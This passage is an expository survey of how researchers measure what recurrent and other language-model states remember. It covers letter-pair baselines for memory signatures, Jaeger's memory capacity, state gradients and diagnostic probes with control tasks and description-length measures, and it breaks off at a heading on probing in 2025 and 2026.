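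The letter "h" occurs 180.1 billion times, and 100.3 billion of those follow a "t". The guesser therefore predicts "t" as the previous letter whenever the current letter is "h", and is right 56% of the time. There are 330.5 billion t's in total, so this rule recovers 30% of them (100.3 / 330.5).

The guesser also predicts "h" whenever it is given "e". This prediction is right only 19% of the time, but "e" is so common that the guesser still recovers almost half of all h's. It never predicts "q", even though "q" is nearly always followed by "u". Because "ou" is far more common than "qu", it predicts "o" whenever it is given "u".

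| Letter to recall | Pair | Pair count (billions) | Letter count (billions) | Recall at lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | th | 100.3 | 330.5 | at least 30% |
| h | he | 86.7 | 180.1 | at least 48% |
| q | qu | at most 4.3 ("ou": 24.5) | 4.3 | 0% |

Within words, guessing a letter's most common predecessor is correct at least 24% of the time, based on the fifty most common letter pairs alone. A state that stored only the latest letter would therefore appear to have some memory at lag 1, and a decoder would recover a previous "h" or "t" far more accurately than a previous "q".

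These figures are only approximate for Koppula's networks because those networks processed different texts. Norvig's letter pairs also leave out spaces, but too few words begin with "h" or "e" to change either guess.

The next letter alone does not help a decoder recover "q", so strong recall of "q" at lag 1 requires the state to have stored something more. The baseline would hardly ever guess "y" either, since no pair that starts with "y" is among the fifty most common, and the best guess before a space is "e". The difference between the strong recall of "q" and the weak recall of "y" therefore probably reflects the network's memory. For "t" and "h", one would have to subtract a good deal of the recall before attributing any of it to the state.

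At longer lags, a fair baseline would need more context, because a decoder that can recover "uestion" from the state can infer the "q" from spelling patterns. At lag k, the baseline should be a model that is given the exact latest k characters and predicts the one before them. Only recall above that model's score has to come from a stored trace of the character itself.

### Memory capacity

Older research avoids this problem by using random inputs. In 2001, Herbert Jaeger defined the *memory capacity* of echo state networks, which are recurrent networks with fixed random internal weights. Training adjusts only the output weights, so an output trained to reproduce a past input is a linear state decoder, much like one row of a memory signature.

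As Jaeger explains in *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks*, the network receives a random number u at each step, independent of all the others. A separate output y_k learns to reproduce the number from k steps earlier. The squared correlation r² between the two is 1 for perfect recall and 0 for none, and memory capacity is the sum over all lags:

```
MC = r²(u_{t−1}, y_1) + r²(u_{t−2}, y_2) + r²(u_{t−3}, y_3) + …
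```

Since the inputs are independent, knowing one gives no help in guessing another. Any success on new data must come from memory.

Jaeger proved that a network with N units has a memory capacity of at most N. A random linear network, which has no tanh, reaches N with probability one if its arithmetic is exact, and its state never preserves a distant input better than a recent one. In practice, rounding errors can greatly reduce this capacity. One linear network with 400 units reached only about 120, whereas another, whose weights preserved the length of the state vector almost perfectly, came close to 400.

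The same capacity can also be spread differently across past inputs. When Jaeger set that network's eigenvalues to 0.999, it recalled inputs from far more than 400 steps back, but r² was only about 0.5 even for the most recent ones. Total capacity was still close to 400, so storing older inputs left less capacity for recent ones.

In a smaller experiment, Jaeger trained a 20-unit tanh network on four lags, then repeated the experiment with input weights 100 times smaller. The table gives the mean squared error on test data.

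| Lag | Input weights ±0.1 | Input weights ±0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0000047 | 0.000035 |
| 8 | 0.00070 | 0.000038 |
| 16 | 0.040 | 0.000034 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.0063 |

The inputs lay between −0.5 and 0.5, so always predicting zero would give an error of 0.083. The output for lag 20 had a higher error than this with the larger weights but a much lower one with the smaller weights, because tanh is almost linear near zero, which makes the network almost linear too.

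Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory Capacity of Nonlinear Recurrent Networks*, showed that the same weights can have the highest or lowest possible memory capacity, depending on the scale of the input. They fed random inputs of +σ or −σ into networks with a simplified version of tanh. If σ is large enough, every unit saturates at +1 or −1, and only the sign of the latest input can be decoded from the state. The capacity is then 1, the minimum under their definition, which includes lag 0. If σ is small enough, the network is linear and the capacity is N, the maximum. Ballarin and colleagues concluded that memory capacity has no practical value for comparing networks. A memory signature also depends on the input, so signatures are comparable only when the networks have processed the same text.

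Jaeger's networks had random weights, but Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much trained networks can store. They trained networks to reproduce a random vector some steps after receiving it. Six types of recurrent network, including plain ones, GRUs and LSTMs, did this almost perfectly if and only if each layer had at least as many units as the vector had numbers. For a vector of 64 numbers, networks with fewer than 64 units made errors that depended on the number of units in the same way for every type. Each unit could therefore store about one real number.

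Collins and colleagues argue that this limit rarely matters in practice. With the same number of parameters, a plain network has about twice as many units as an LSTM, because it needs only a quarter as many weights per pair of units. If storage were the bottleneck, the plain network should do better. Yet all the network types performed nearly the same at predicting characters in Wikipedia text when they had equal numbers of parameters. This supports the suspicion that Koppula's larger networks had lower perplexity because they had more weights rather than because they stored more characters. However, the storage test was a simple one in which the network had to keep one vector, while a language model has to keep updating its state as new text arrives.

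### How exact is a memory signature?

Koppula and colleagues write that their method reveals "exactly how much and what history is encoded" in the state. The letter-pair baseline shows one way in which recall can overstate memory. It can also understate it, as a network with a single unit illustrates. Suppose the network reads digits and updates its state by

```
h = 0.1 · h_prev + x
```

A simple recurrent unit could add each new digit to a tenth of its previous state. If it starts at 0 and reads 3, 1 and 4, its state is 3, then 1.3, then 4.13. The digits of the final state are the inputs in reverse order, so a decoder that separates decimal digits recovers all of them. A linear decoder recovers almost nothing beyond the latest digit. For random digits, its r² at lag 2, the digit two steps before the latest, is about 0.0001. Both decoders use the same state, so the measured memory depends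 on the decoder as well as the network.

Numerical precision only loosely limits how much of the past input a recurrent state can store. The state of a GRU with 640 units, stored at 32 bits per unit, has 20,480 bits. A character from a 34-symbol alphabet takes about 5.1 bits, so the state could in principle distinguish all texts of up to about 4,000 characters. No trained network is likely to come near this limit, and no realistic decoder could recover that much text. The amount a particular decoder can recover is a more useful measure, but it is only a lower bound on what the state contains.

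Recall accuracy is also a rough measure of that bound. A decoder that narrows a character down to two equally likely candidates has learned a lot, yet is right only half the time. If the decoder outputs probabilities, one can use its cross-entropy instead:

```
information about the character ≥ entropy of the character − decoder's cross-entropy
```

If the character's entropy is 4 bits and the decoder's average cross-entropy on new text is 1 bit, the state and the character share at least 3 bits of information. Some of that may come from neighbouring letters, so adding up the results for different lags would count the same information several times.

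Decoding from LSTMs leaves a further gap because the decoders read only the cell state c, while the next step also receives the hidden state h. The output gate used to compute h from c depends on the previous hidden state, so h may contain information that c does not.

### Decoding the state into predictions

A decoder can also predict the next word from a state. In *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings*, Sawatzky, Bergner and Popowich (2019) did this for a two-layer LSTM with 300 units per layer, trained on the Penn Treebank. They saved 17 vectors at each step: the word's vector and, for each layer, the gates, the candidate, the old content kept by the forget gate, the new content, the cell state and the hidden state. They trained a separate linear decoder for each vector to predict the next word.

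Their tool displays each vector as a coloured rectangle with a small bar chart of its most likely next words. The colour shows which part of speech dominates the predictions, and fades towards white when none does. Every vector appears in the same form, so users can follow a prediction through the network. In one sentence, "she emphasized" follows a quotation. When the network processed "she", the old content of the second layer still suggested a noun, while the new content and the updated cell state both suggested a verb.

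The decoder for the second layer's hidden state had a perplexity of 70, close to the LSTM's own 66.5. This is a useful but easy check, since the LSTM makes its predictions from that vector. The decoders for the second layer's cell state and surviving old content had perplexities several orders of magnitude higher than the others. Sawatzky and colleagues explain that these vectors carry information for later steps, and that the output gate has to select what is relevant to the current one.

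That is probably part of the reason, but missing information alone can't explain a result this bad. A decoder that ignored the state and gave all 14,787 words in the vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 14,787. Perplexities several orders of magnitude above the rest suggest that the linear decoders fitted these vectors badly. Cell states can take large values, which may have led the decoders to give wrong words extremely high probabilities.

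Forward and backward decoders can disagree without contradiction, because the cell state may hold a good record of past characters but be of little use for predicting the next word until the gates have acted on it. Koppula's team found much the same for single characters, where strong memory did not go with good prediction.

### State gradients

Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, measured memory without training a decoder. They calculated how much each number in the cell state would change if each number in an earlier word's vector changed slightly. For a lag of k words, this gives a matrix G:

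```
change in c_t ≈ G · change in x_{t−k}
```

They averaged G over all positions in a text and applied a singular value decomposition to the result. This gives a set of perpendicular directions in the space of word vectors. Each direction has a singular value that measures how strongly changing the earlier word's vector in that direction affects the state.

The LSTM had 256 cells and 64-dimensional word vectors, and was trained on the Penn Treebank. The singular values fell sharply over the first five words or so, but some influence remained even at a lag of about 30 words. Memory also became more selective as the lag grew. If all 64 directions mattered equally, the largest singular value would make up 1.6% of the total. At a lag of 29, it made up 16%. In a second LSTM, which used word vectors from a separate model trained on much more text, it made up 50%.

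Verwimp's team also compared types of words and found that pronouns had the largest singular value (1.95), followed by nouns (1.66) and verbs (1.65), with adverbs, conjunctions and prepositions last (1.44). They concluded that the LSTM remembers pronouns more strongly. However, these figures are for a lag of zero, so they measure how strongly a word affects the state when the network reads it, not how long the effect lasts.

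The same matrix can track a property such as grammatical number. The team subtracted the average vector of plural nouns from that of singular nouns, scaled the difference to length 1, and called it d. They then compared its effect with that of the best-remembered direction:

```
relative memory = |G · d| / largest singular value
```

The LSTM preserved the distinction between singular and plural slightly better than the distinction between common nouns and names at a lag of zero, but less well at all longer lags.

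State gradients have an advantage over memory signatures because regularities in spelling and grammar cannot inflate them. If the state did not depend on an earlier word, the gradient would be zero, however easy that word was to guess. But gradients measure how sensitive the state is to a word, not how easily the word can be decoded from it, and a stored value can shrink without becoming harder to decode. As in RNNVis, averaging can also hide a word's influence, because opposite effects in different contexts cancel.

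When the task determines what a network must store, researchers can sometimes read its state by changing coordinates. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) did this for networks that had to keep repeating a sequence of inputs. The new coordinates separated the stored inputs, which had overlapped across the units.

### Recovering text from newer models

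Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different texts lead to different internal representations in Transformer language models. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models, and presented an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs the exact input text from these representations. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, recovered natural texts of up to 17 tokens using only the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens.

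Unlike a recurrent state, however, a Transformer's hidden states grow in number with the length of the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) defines the task for models like GPT-2 as recovering a text of T tokens from T vectors, one for each position. A recurrent state has a fixed size, so it has to compress a long text and lose some of it. *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* (2026) notes that this compression can create a bottleneck when a model has to recall precise details.

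Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, studied which details Mamba loses. Their method resembles a memory signature, but one decoder reconstructs the whole text instead of a single token. They ran a frozen Mamba model over a text and copied its final state into a second Mamba trained to reproduce the text from the beginning. They tested models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters on texts of 4 to 256 tokens, with a separate decoder for each length.

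They scored the reconstructions by their overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. The smallest model scored 98.6 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.5 for 256. Tokens near the beginning were up to six times as likely to be missing as those near the end. The losses were also uneven across types of content, as these results for 256 tokens show:

| Text | Overlap, smallest model |
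|---|---|
| Web pages | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
| Tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Random numbers | 0.5 |

The smallest model's reconstructions of news text left out 50.8% of numbers, compared with 22.7% for the largest model. Reconstructions omitted names of organisations more often than any other type of name. When a text consisted of one token repeated more than four times, the decoder usually produced the right token but the wrong number of repetitions.

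Hossain and colleagues suggest that Mamba forgets what was rare in its training data. In a sample of that data, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, compared with about 16,000 times for each determiner, such as "the". Mamba also lost more tokens from texts that it predicted less well.

But the decoder is itself a language model, so it can fill gaps with likely words. It can often restore a missing "the" but almost never a missing random number. The drop from 66.5 to 0.5 therefore reflects both information lost from the state and the decoder's inability to predict what was missing, which is the letter-pair problem on a larger scale. Running the decoder from a blank state would show how much it can predict on its own. Hossain's team acknowledge that decoder errors may account for some omissions, but argue that their method is sound because it reproduces known effects of text length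 and model size. Those effects would appear even if the decoder had predicted many of the common words without information from the state.

These results are compatible with the strong memory of "q" in Koppula's GRU, even though "q" is also rare. Even "q" appears thousands of times in the training of a character-level network, and the signature covers only the last few characters, whereas Mamba had to keep up to 256 tokens from a far larger vocabulary.

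The same question arises when the decoder is a large language model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes training models such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to reconstruct a prompt from another model's activations. Such a decoder has learned a great deal about text before it receives any activations. *Control tasks*, which researchers devised for probes, measure how much a decoder can learn by itself.

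Many newer recurrent layers have a readout of their own. As *SinkState* (2026) describes, the layer turns each token into a key k and a value v, both vectors, and adds their product to a matrix H. To read from the matrix, it multiplies H by a query q:

```
H = α · H_prev + v · kᵀ
output = H · q
```

The term v · kᵀ is a matrix of every product of a number in v and a number in k. If the query equals a stored key of length 1, and all the other keys are perpendicular to it, the output is the stored value, reduced only by the later factors α. In 64 dimensions, at most 64 keys can be perpendicular to one another, so stored values start to interfere when there are more than 64 keys.

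For example, let α = 1 and suppose the layer stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0), then the value 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The keys are not perpendicular, so a query with the first returns 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 6.2, and a query with the second returns 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.

Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, reduces this interference by removing some of what the matrix already holds under the new key before writing the new value. If it removes all of it, a query with the second key returns exactly 2, but a query with the first key returns 4.4 instead of 5.

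## Probing the state for grammar and testing whether the network uses it

Probes, or diagnostic classifiers, are state decoders that recover a property of the text, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, instead of a past input. Their success is harder to interpret. The network receives each character directly and can only keep or lose it, but the subject's number has to be inferred from the words. If the probe gives the right answer, the network may have inferred the number, or the probe may have inferred it from words still stored in the state.

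### Length, words and order

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, probed sentence vectors for three simple properties. They trained LSTMs to compress a Wikipedia sentence into one vector of 100 to 1,000 numbers and reproduce the sentence from that vector. One probe predicted from the vector which of eight ranges the sentence's length fell into. A second also received a word and predicted whether the sentence contained it. A third received the vector and two words from the sentence and predicted which word came first.

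With enough dimensions, the length probe was right 82–87% of the time, compared with 20.1% for always guessing the most common range. The order probe reached 91%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adi and colleagues also tried a much simpler sentence vector, the average of the word vectors. The order probe still reached 70% with it, even though averaging discards word order.

This is because some words usually come before others. When the team removed the sentence vector and gave the probe only the two words, accuracy fell by about 3 points for the average and by far more for the LSTM. When they shuffled the words of each sentence, accuracy fell to chance for the average but hardly changed for the LSTM, so the LSTM's vector does store word order. Like the letter-pair baseline for memory signatures, these controls measure what a probe can guess from regular patterns in language.

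Probes also predicted sentence length from the average of the word vectors with 45–65% accuracy. Word vectors point in many directions and partly cancel, so longer sentences tend to have shorter average vectors. This lets a probe estimate sentence length even though averaging wasn't designed to record it.

### Two ways to do arithmetic

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, used probes to study how a network carries out a computation. They trained 20 GRUs, each with 15 units, on bracketed arithmetic such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). Each network reads one number, operator or bracket at a time and outputs the result at the end. The training expressions contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers, and the test expressions up to nine. Most of the GRUs also handled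 lengths missing from training, though their errors grew slowly with length. The team analysed the best GRU.

There are two natural ways to evaluate such an expression from left to right. The *recursive* strategy computes each bracket separately. When a bracket opens, this strategy stores the result so far and the pending operator, then combines them with the bracket's value when the bracket closes. The *cumulative* strategy keeps one running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. Besides the total, it has to remember only signs, because a minus before a bracket reverses the operators inside.

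For the expression above, the two strategies need these numbers:

| Symbol just read | Recursive result | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Final bracket | −1 | −1 |

The cumulative and recursive strategies both end at −1, but each requires the state to hold a different sequence of numbers along the way. Hupkes and colleagues trained probes to predict each sequence from the hidden state after every symbol, using linear probes so that they would read out a number rather than compute it. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the targets for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. Another probe predicted whether the network was currently adding or subtracting. It was right at least 98% of the time for expressions of up to five numbers, and 93% for nine.

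In an expression such as (((5 − 2) − 3) + 7), where all the brackets open at the start, both strategies produce the same numbers at every step. The recursive probe would therefore have some success even on a state that contains only the running total, so the 0.52 does not necessarily mean that the network partly follows the recursive strategy.

The cumulative strategy does not fit perfectly either. The probe for the running total did badly on expressions such as (5 − (2 − (3 + 7))), where all the brackets close at the end. These should be easier for the cumulative strategy because it never has to return to an earlier sign in them. The probe's output also changed a little with every symbol, while a true running total changes only when a number arrives. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU follows roughly the cumulative strategy but takes in each number more gradually. They did not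 alter the total in the state to see whether the answer would change with it.

### Subject number in a language model

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, did take that further step with a language model trained on ordinary text, the two-layer Wikipedia LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues later found the number units. The model had to give the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in sentences with at least three words between subject and verb. It did so in 78.1% of natural sentences and 70.7% of nonsense versions, in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the originals.

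The team trained ten probes, one for each state vector and gate in each layer, to predict the number of the main verb from the state at any word in the sentence. They then tested them separately on sentences where the language model chose the right verb and sentences where it chose the wrong one:

| State vector | Model chose the right verb | Model chose the wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, hidden state | 74% | 57% |
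| First layer, cell state | 76% | 58% |
| Second layer, hidden state | 90% | 62% |
| Second layer, cell state | 91% | 65% |

To see when the information about number becomes unreliable, Giulianelli and colleagues used sentences with an *attractor*, a noun of the opposite number, three words after the subject. They trained a separate probe for each position between subject and verb and tested every probe at every position. In sentences the model got right, accuracy dipped slightly at the attractor. In the others, it was already lower at the subject and the next word, before the attractor appeared, and it fell below 50% in the two positions after the attractor. Accuracy below 50% suggests that the state now tended to indicate the attractor's number, though Giulianelli and colleagues concluded only that the information had gone.

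Testing the probes across positions also showed that the format in which the network stores grammatical number changes over the sentence. Probes trained at the subject or at the verb did poorly elsewhere, while those trained in between worked at one another's positions. The network seems to represent number one way at the noun and another way between the noun and the verb. A single probe trained on all positions at once can fail to reveal this change.

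The intervention came right after the subject, where the trouble seemed to start. Giulianelli and colleagues paused the network, let the probes predict the number from the hidden and cell states, and computed how far each prediction was from the correct answer. They then moved the state slightly in the direction that reduces this error:

```
h_new = h − 0.5 · ∂(probe error)/∂h
```

They changed c in the same way and let the network read on. The table shows how often it then preferred the right verb.

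| Sentences | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense | 70.7% | 75.6% |

The effect lasted to the end of the sentence, and probes on the gates improved too, although the team had not modified them. Predictions for the other words hardly changed. For "An official estimate issued in 2003", the score of the correct verb "suggests" stayed almost the same, while the score of the incorrect "suggest" fell clearly below it.

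The natural set has only 41 sentences, so the rise from 78.1% to 85.4% means the model got three more right. In the nonsense set, which has 369, it got 18 more right. The researchers supplied the correct number for every sentence, so the result is evidence about what the state does, not a way to improve the model's grammar. They did not report the effect of an equally large change to the state in a random direction.

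### Present or used

A probe's success on new sentences is evidence that the state contains information about number, and the change in the network's verbs is evidence that the network uses what the probe picked up. A state can contain information that doesn't determine the output. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) probed a bidirectional LSTM trained to restore missing word endings in Basque and found that the state largely contained the information needed for the right ending even when the network chose a wrong one.

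Pushing the state along a probe's direction tests whether that direction can influence the output, but not whether the network normally depends on it. To test dependence, one can remove the direction and measure how much worse the network performs, a method that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits to Elazar and colleagues. Removal can also mislead if the network has other copies of the information, as with the sentiment unit.

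### What an untrained network scores

Even the weaker claim, that training taught the network to represent a property, requires comparing the network with an untrained one, whose weights are still random. Zhang and Bowman (2018) made this comparison for LSTMs in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. Their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted each word's part of speech. The simplest baseline ignores the state and gives each word its most frequent tag. The other two columns show results for the first layer of the untrained LSTM and of a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences.

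| Share of the labelled data used to train the probe | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

When the probe was trained on all the data, its accuracy was only three points lower for an LSTM with random weights than for a trained one. With 1% of the data, accuracy for the untrained LSTM fell below the most-frequent-tag baseline, while accuracy for the trained one was still almost 95%.

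Zhang and Bowman suspected that a random network mixes nearby words together but retains the information about them, so a probe trained on enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. They tested this by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from a single hidden state. The untrained LSTMs did better at this than every trained one. Training had improved how the networks represented grammar but made them worse at preserving exact words.

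### Random tags as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation directly. They worked with ELMo, a bidirectional LSTM language model whose states many systems used as word vectors. A *control task* keeps the sentences but gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which then applies wherever the word occurs. "Cat" might always be a preposition. Since these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two tasks is the probe's *selectivity*:

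```
selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags
```

On ELMo's first LSTM layer, very different probes did equally well on the real tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gains a tenth of a point on real tags, and its ability to memorise is enough to explain that gain. Shrinking the hidden layer reliably helped restrain probes, but dropout, the most popular method, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.

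Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first LSTM layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity helps a probe more on the first layer because that layer is closer to the input words. A probe on an untrained LSTM was nearly as accurate as the one on the second layer, at 96.3%, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

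The results were less clear on a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. A probe with a hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time, and a simpler, bilinear probe 89.0%. But the hidden-layer probe scored 93.0% on the random version of the task, so its selectivity was negative. Hewitt and Liang still thought that simple probes might be unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

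### Counting bits

Selectivity requires the researcher to choose a probe that is neither too weak nor too strong. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, wanted a measure that depends less on this choice. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the states, but only Alice has the tags, and she has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct tag a probability of p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.014 bits when p is 0.99.

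Bob needs the probe too, so its cost has to count. In the *online code*, Alice sends the first small block of tags without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

```
code length = t_1 · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(tags in block i+1 | their states)
```

Here t_1 is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible tags, and p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the probe learns from few examples, the later blocks soon take few bits to encode. The alternative is a *variational code*, which adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed to encode the tags.

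Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a large probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths are for the online code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, below the LSTMs | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
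| Second LSTM layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

In the first row, accuracy is higher for the random tags because a word's vector determines its random tag, but not whether a word like "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. The code is still longer for the random tags, because the probe has to learn each word's tag individually. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags eight times, but the code was shorter for the real tags every time.

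The variational code led to the same conclusions, and its training method also removes units the probe does not need. On the first LSTM layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment on parts of speech, random weights above the word vectors lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7% but lengthened the code from 192 to 294 kilobits.

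### A state cannot know more than its input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole idea of restraining probes. If the aim is to measure how much information the state h contains about a property T, the natural measure is mutual information:

```
I(T; h) = H(T) − H(T | h)
```

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. The cross-entropy bound given for memory signatures also applies here, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the state encodes the grammar or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can learn the task from the state only if the state contains the information.

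The argument has an awkward consequence. The network computes h from the text, and processing can lose information but never add any:

```
I(T; h) ≤ I(T; text)
```

If no two texts produce the same state, one could in principle recover the text from the state, so the state contains as much information about the text's grammar as the text itself does. A perfect probe would then give the same result for every such network, trained or not. It would measure how well a text determines its own grammar, which is a property of the language.

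For example, after the one-unit network from the discussion of memory signatures reads 3, 1 and 4, its state is 4.13. That number also determines whether the sum of the digits is prime, so a strong enough probe could learn to predict this from the state, even though the network never computes the sum or tests whether it is prime.

Pimentel and colleagues illustrated the point by comparing BERT, a Transformer that represents each word in its context, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector everywhere. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits, which falls to 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 bits given BERT's. BERT gave the higher estimate of information in only five of eleven languages. In theory its estimate can never be the lower one, so the other results come from imperfect probes and limited data. Pimentel and colleagues conceded that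 what matters in practice is how easy the information is to extract, and left defining ease to later work.

Their proof concerns BERT and ignores the limits of numerical precision. The assumption that different texts produce distinct states is less safe for recurrent networks, because the state has a fixed size and training can move the states for different texts together, as in the parity networks of van Rossem and Saxe. Where that happens, the state contains less information than the text, and which information is lost is a property of the network.

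### How strong should a probe be?

Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks because selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though learning a language requires a lot of memorising, starting with its words. Their other objection was that the random tags depend only on the word, so the ideal solution is a lookup table, which is nothing like natural grammar.

Hewitt and Liang's larger probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while their linear probe usually got such words right. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the larger probe was combining two separate clues, a plural ending and a proper name, into a distinction that ELMo itself did not make. Pimentel and colleagues replied that more accurate probes make fewer errors overall, so these mistakes are a reason to use a better probe.

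*Probing via Prompting* (2022) probes a language model by prompting it. The method got 74.48% of random tags right, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the measure's assumption that random tags cannot be in the representation, since each tag depends on the word's identity, which the representation does contain.

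Linear probes can also miss information that the network uses. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) studied GRUs that had to repeat a sequence of symbols. The small GRUs stored the symbols at different scales instead of in different directions, much as the digits of 4.13 have different place values. A probe designed for this format read the sequence almost perfectly. In networks with 64 units, interventions based on this format worked 87% of the time, compared with 1% for interventions based on a linear code for pairs of symbols.

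Later the same year, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) proposed a compromise between accuracy and simplicity in *Pareto Probing*. Seeking only accuracy would make probing an ordinary tagging contest. But the best input for the very simplest probes is a *one-hot* code, a vector with a single 1 that marks which word it is, so seeking only simplicity would lead to the odd conclusion that this code contains more grammar than BERT. They therefore plot accuracy against complexity for many probes and compare the whole curves. They also argue that tagging single words is too easy a test, since the word itself gives away most of the answer. When the task was to parse whole sentences, BERT and similar models did far better than context-free word vectors.

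The same team also cautioned that the variational code length depends on which weights the researcher assumes in advance to be likely, and the researcher can choose that assumption to favour a particular kind of probe.

How strong a probe should be depends on the claim it is meant to support. Researchers should use the strongest decoder the data can support to find out what information survives in the state, but prefer a probe that could not easily compute a grammatical property itself when testing whether the network has computed it. Probe accuracy alone cannot show that the network uses the property, however strong or weak the probe is.

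### The same tests for memory signatures

The decoders behind memory signatures are large and nonlinear, so they would probably score poorly on selectivity. A low score matters less here because Hewitt and Liang's control does not suit this target. With 34 characters, random labels would just rename the characters, and a decoder that can recover a "q" can as easily learn to call it "7", so selectivity would be close to zero by construction. A better control for memorisation would give a random label to every distinct run of, say, four characters, which a decoder could learn only by storing a very large table.

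The more important comparison is with an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman's neighbouring-word task measures a memory signature for words, and untrained networks did better on it than trained ones. A strong signature may therefore come entirely from the architecture. Zhang and Bowman's results also differed by layer. The first layer was better for the immediate neighbours and the second tended to be better for more distant words, especially when the weights were random. Koppula and colleagues report no signatures for untrained networks, so it is unclear how much of the pattern across their networks' layers comes from training.

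Code length would suit memory signatures well. It could replace recall accuracy when researchers compare the state with a baseline that receives the exact later characters, and it would also account for how much data each decoder needs.

Pimentel's inequality is less of a problem for memory signatures than for grammar probes. The text contains its own past characters with certainty, so comparing the state with the input estimates how much of the text the state has lost, which is what a memory signature is meant to measure.

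None of this would show that the network uses the information. Koppula and colleagues call recall the first step in maintaining long-range dependencies, but they did not change the state to see whether a remembered character affects the next prediction. Giulianelli's gradient method could be tried on their networks, but a decoder with millions of parameters may change its answer after a tiny shift in the state that makes no difference to the network. If the network's prediction then stayed the same, one could not tell whether the network does not use the character or the decoder's new answer was wrong.

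### Probing in 2025 and 2026

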